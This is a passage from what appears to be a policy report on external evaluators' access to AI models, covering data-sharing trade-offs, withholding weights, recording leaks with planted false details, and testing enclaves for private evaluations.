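| Customers' conversations | Let the developer run searches and report totals | Totals for rare cases may identify someone |
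| Evaluators' private questions | Send some under a no-logging promise and hold the rest back | The evaluator can't fully check the promise |

Developers shouldn't give evaluators copies of the weights of their most capable closed models, because a theft couldn't be undone and evaluators can run nearly all the useful tests through an interface. There is also no safe way yet to publish full training methods or working attacks on safeguards that the developer hasn't repaired.

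It is less clear whether many evaluators, rather than just a few trusted ones, could safely have remote access to a leading model's internals. Developers and evaluators could find out by keeping a joint record of every project, leak and near miss, sorted by type of data, as METR's record is. About 60 similar projects without a leak would suggest a leak rate below 5% per project, provided that someone would have noticed any leak. To make leaks easier to notice, a developer could give each evaluator a slightly different harmless false detail and watch for these details appearing elsewhere.

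An evaluator could check whether enclaves are practical by running the same private test on the same model twice, once through the ordinary interface and once in an enclave on neutral premises. If the scores matched and the extra cost was modest, evaluators could use their best questions without trusting the developer's promise not to keep them.
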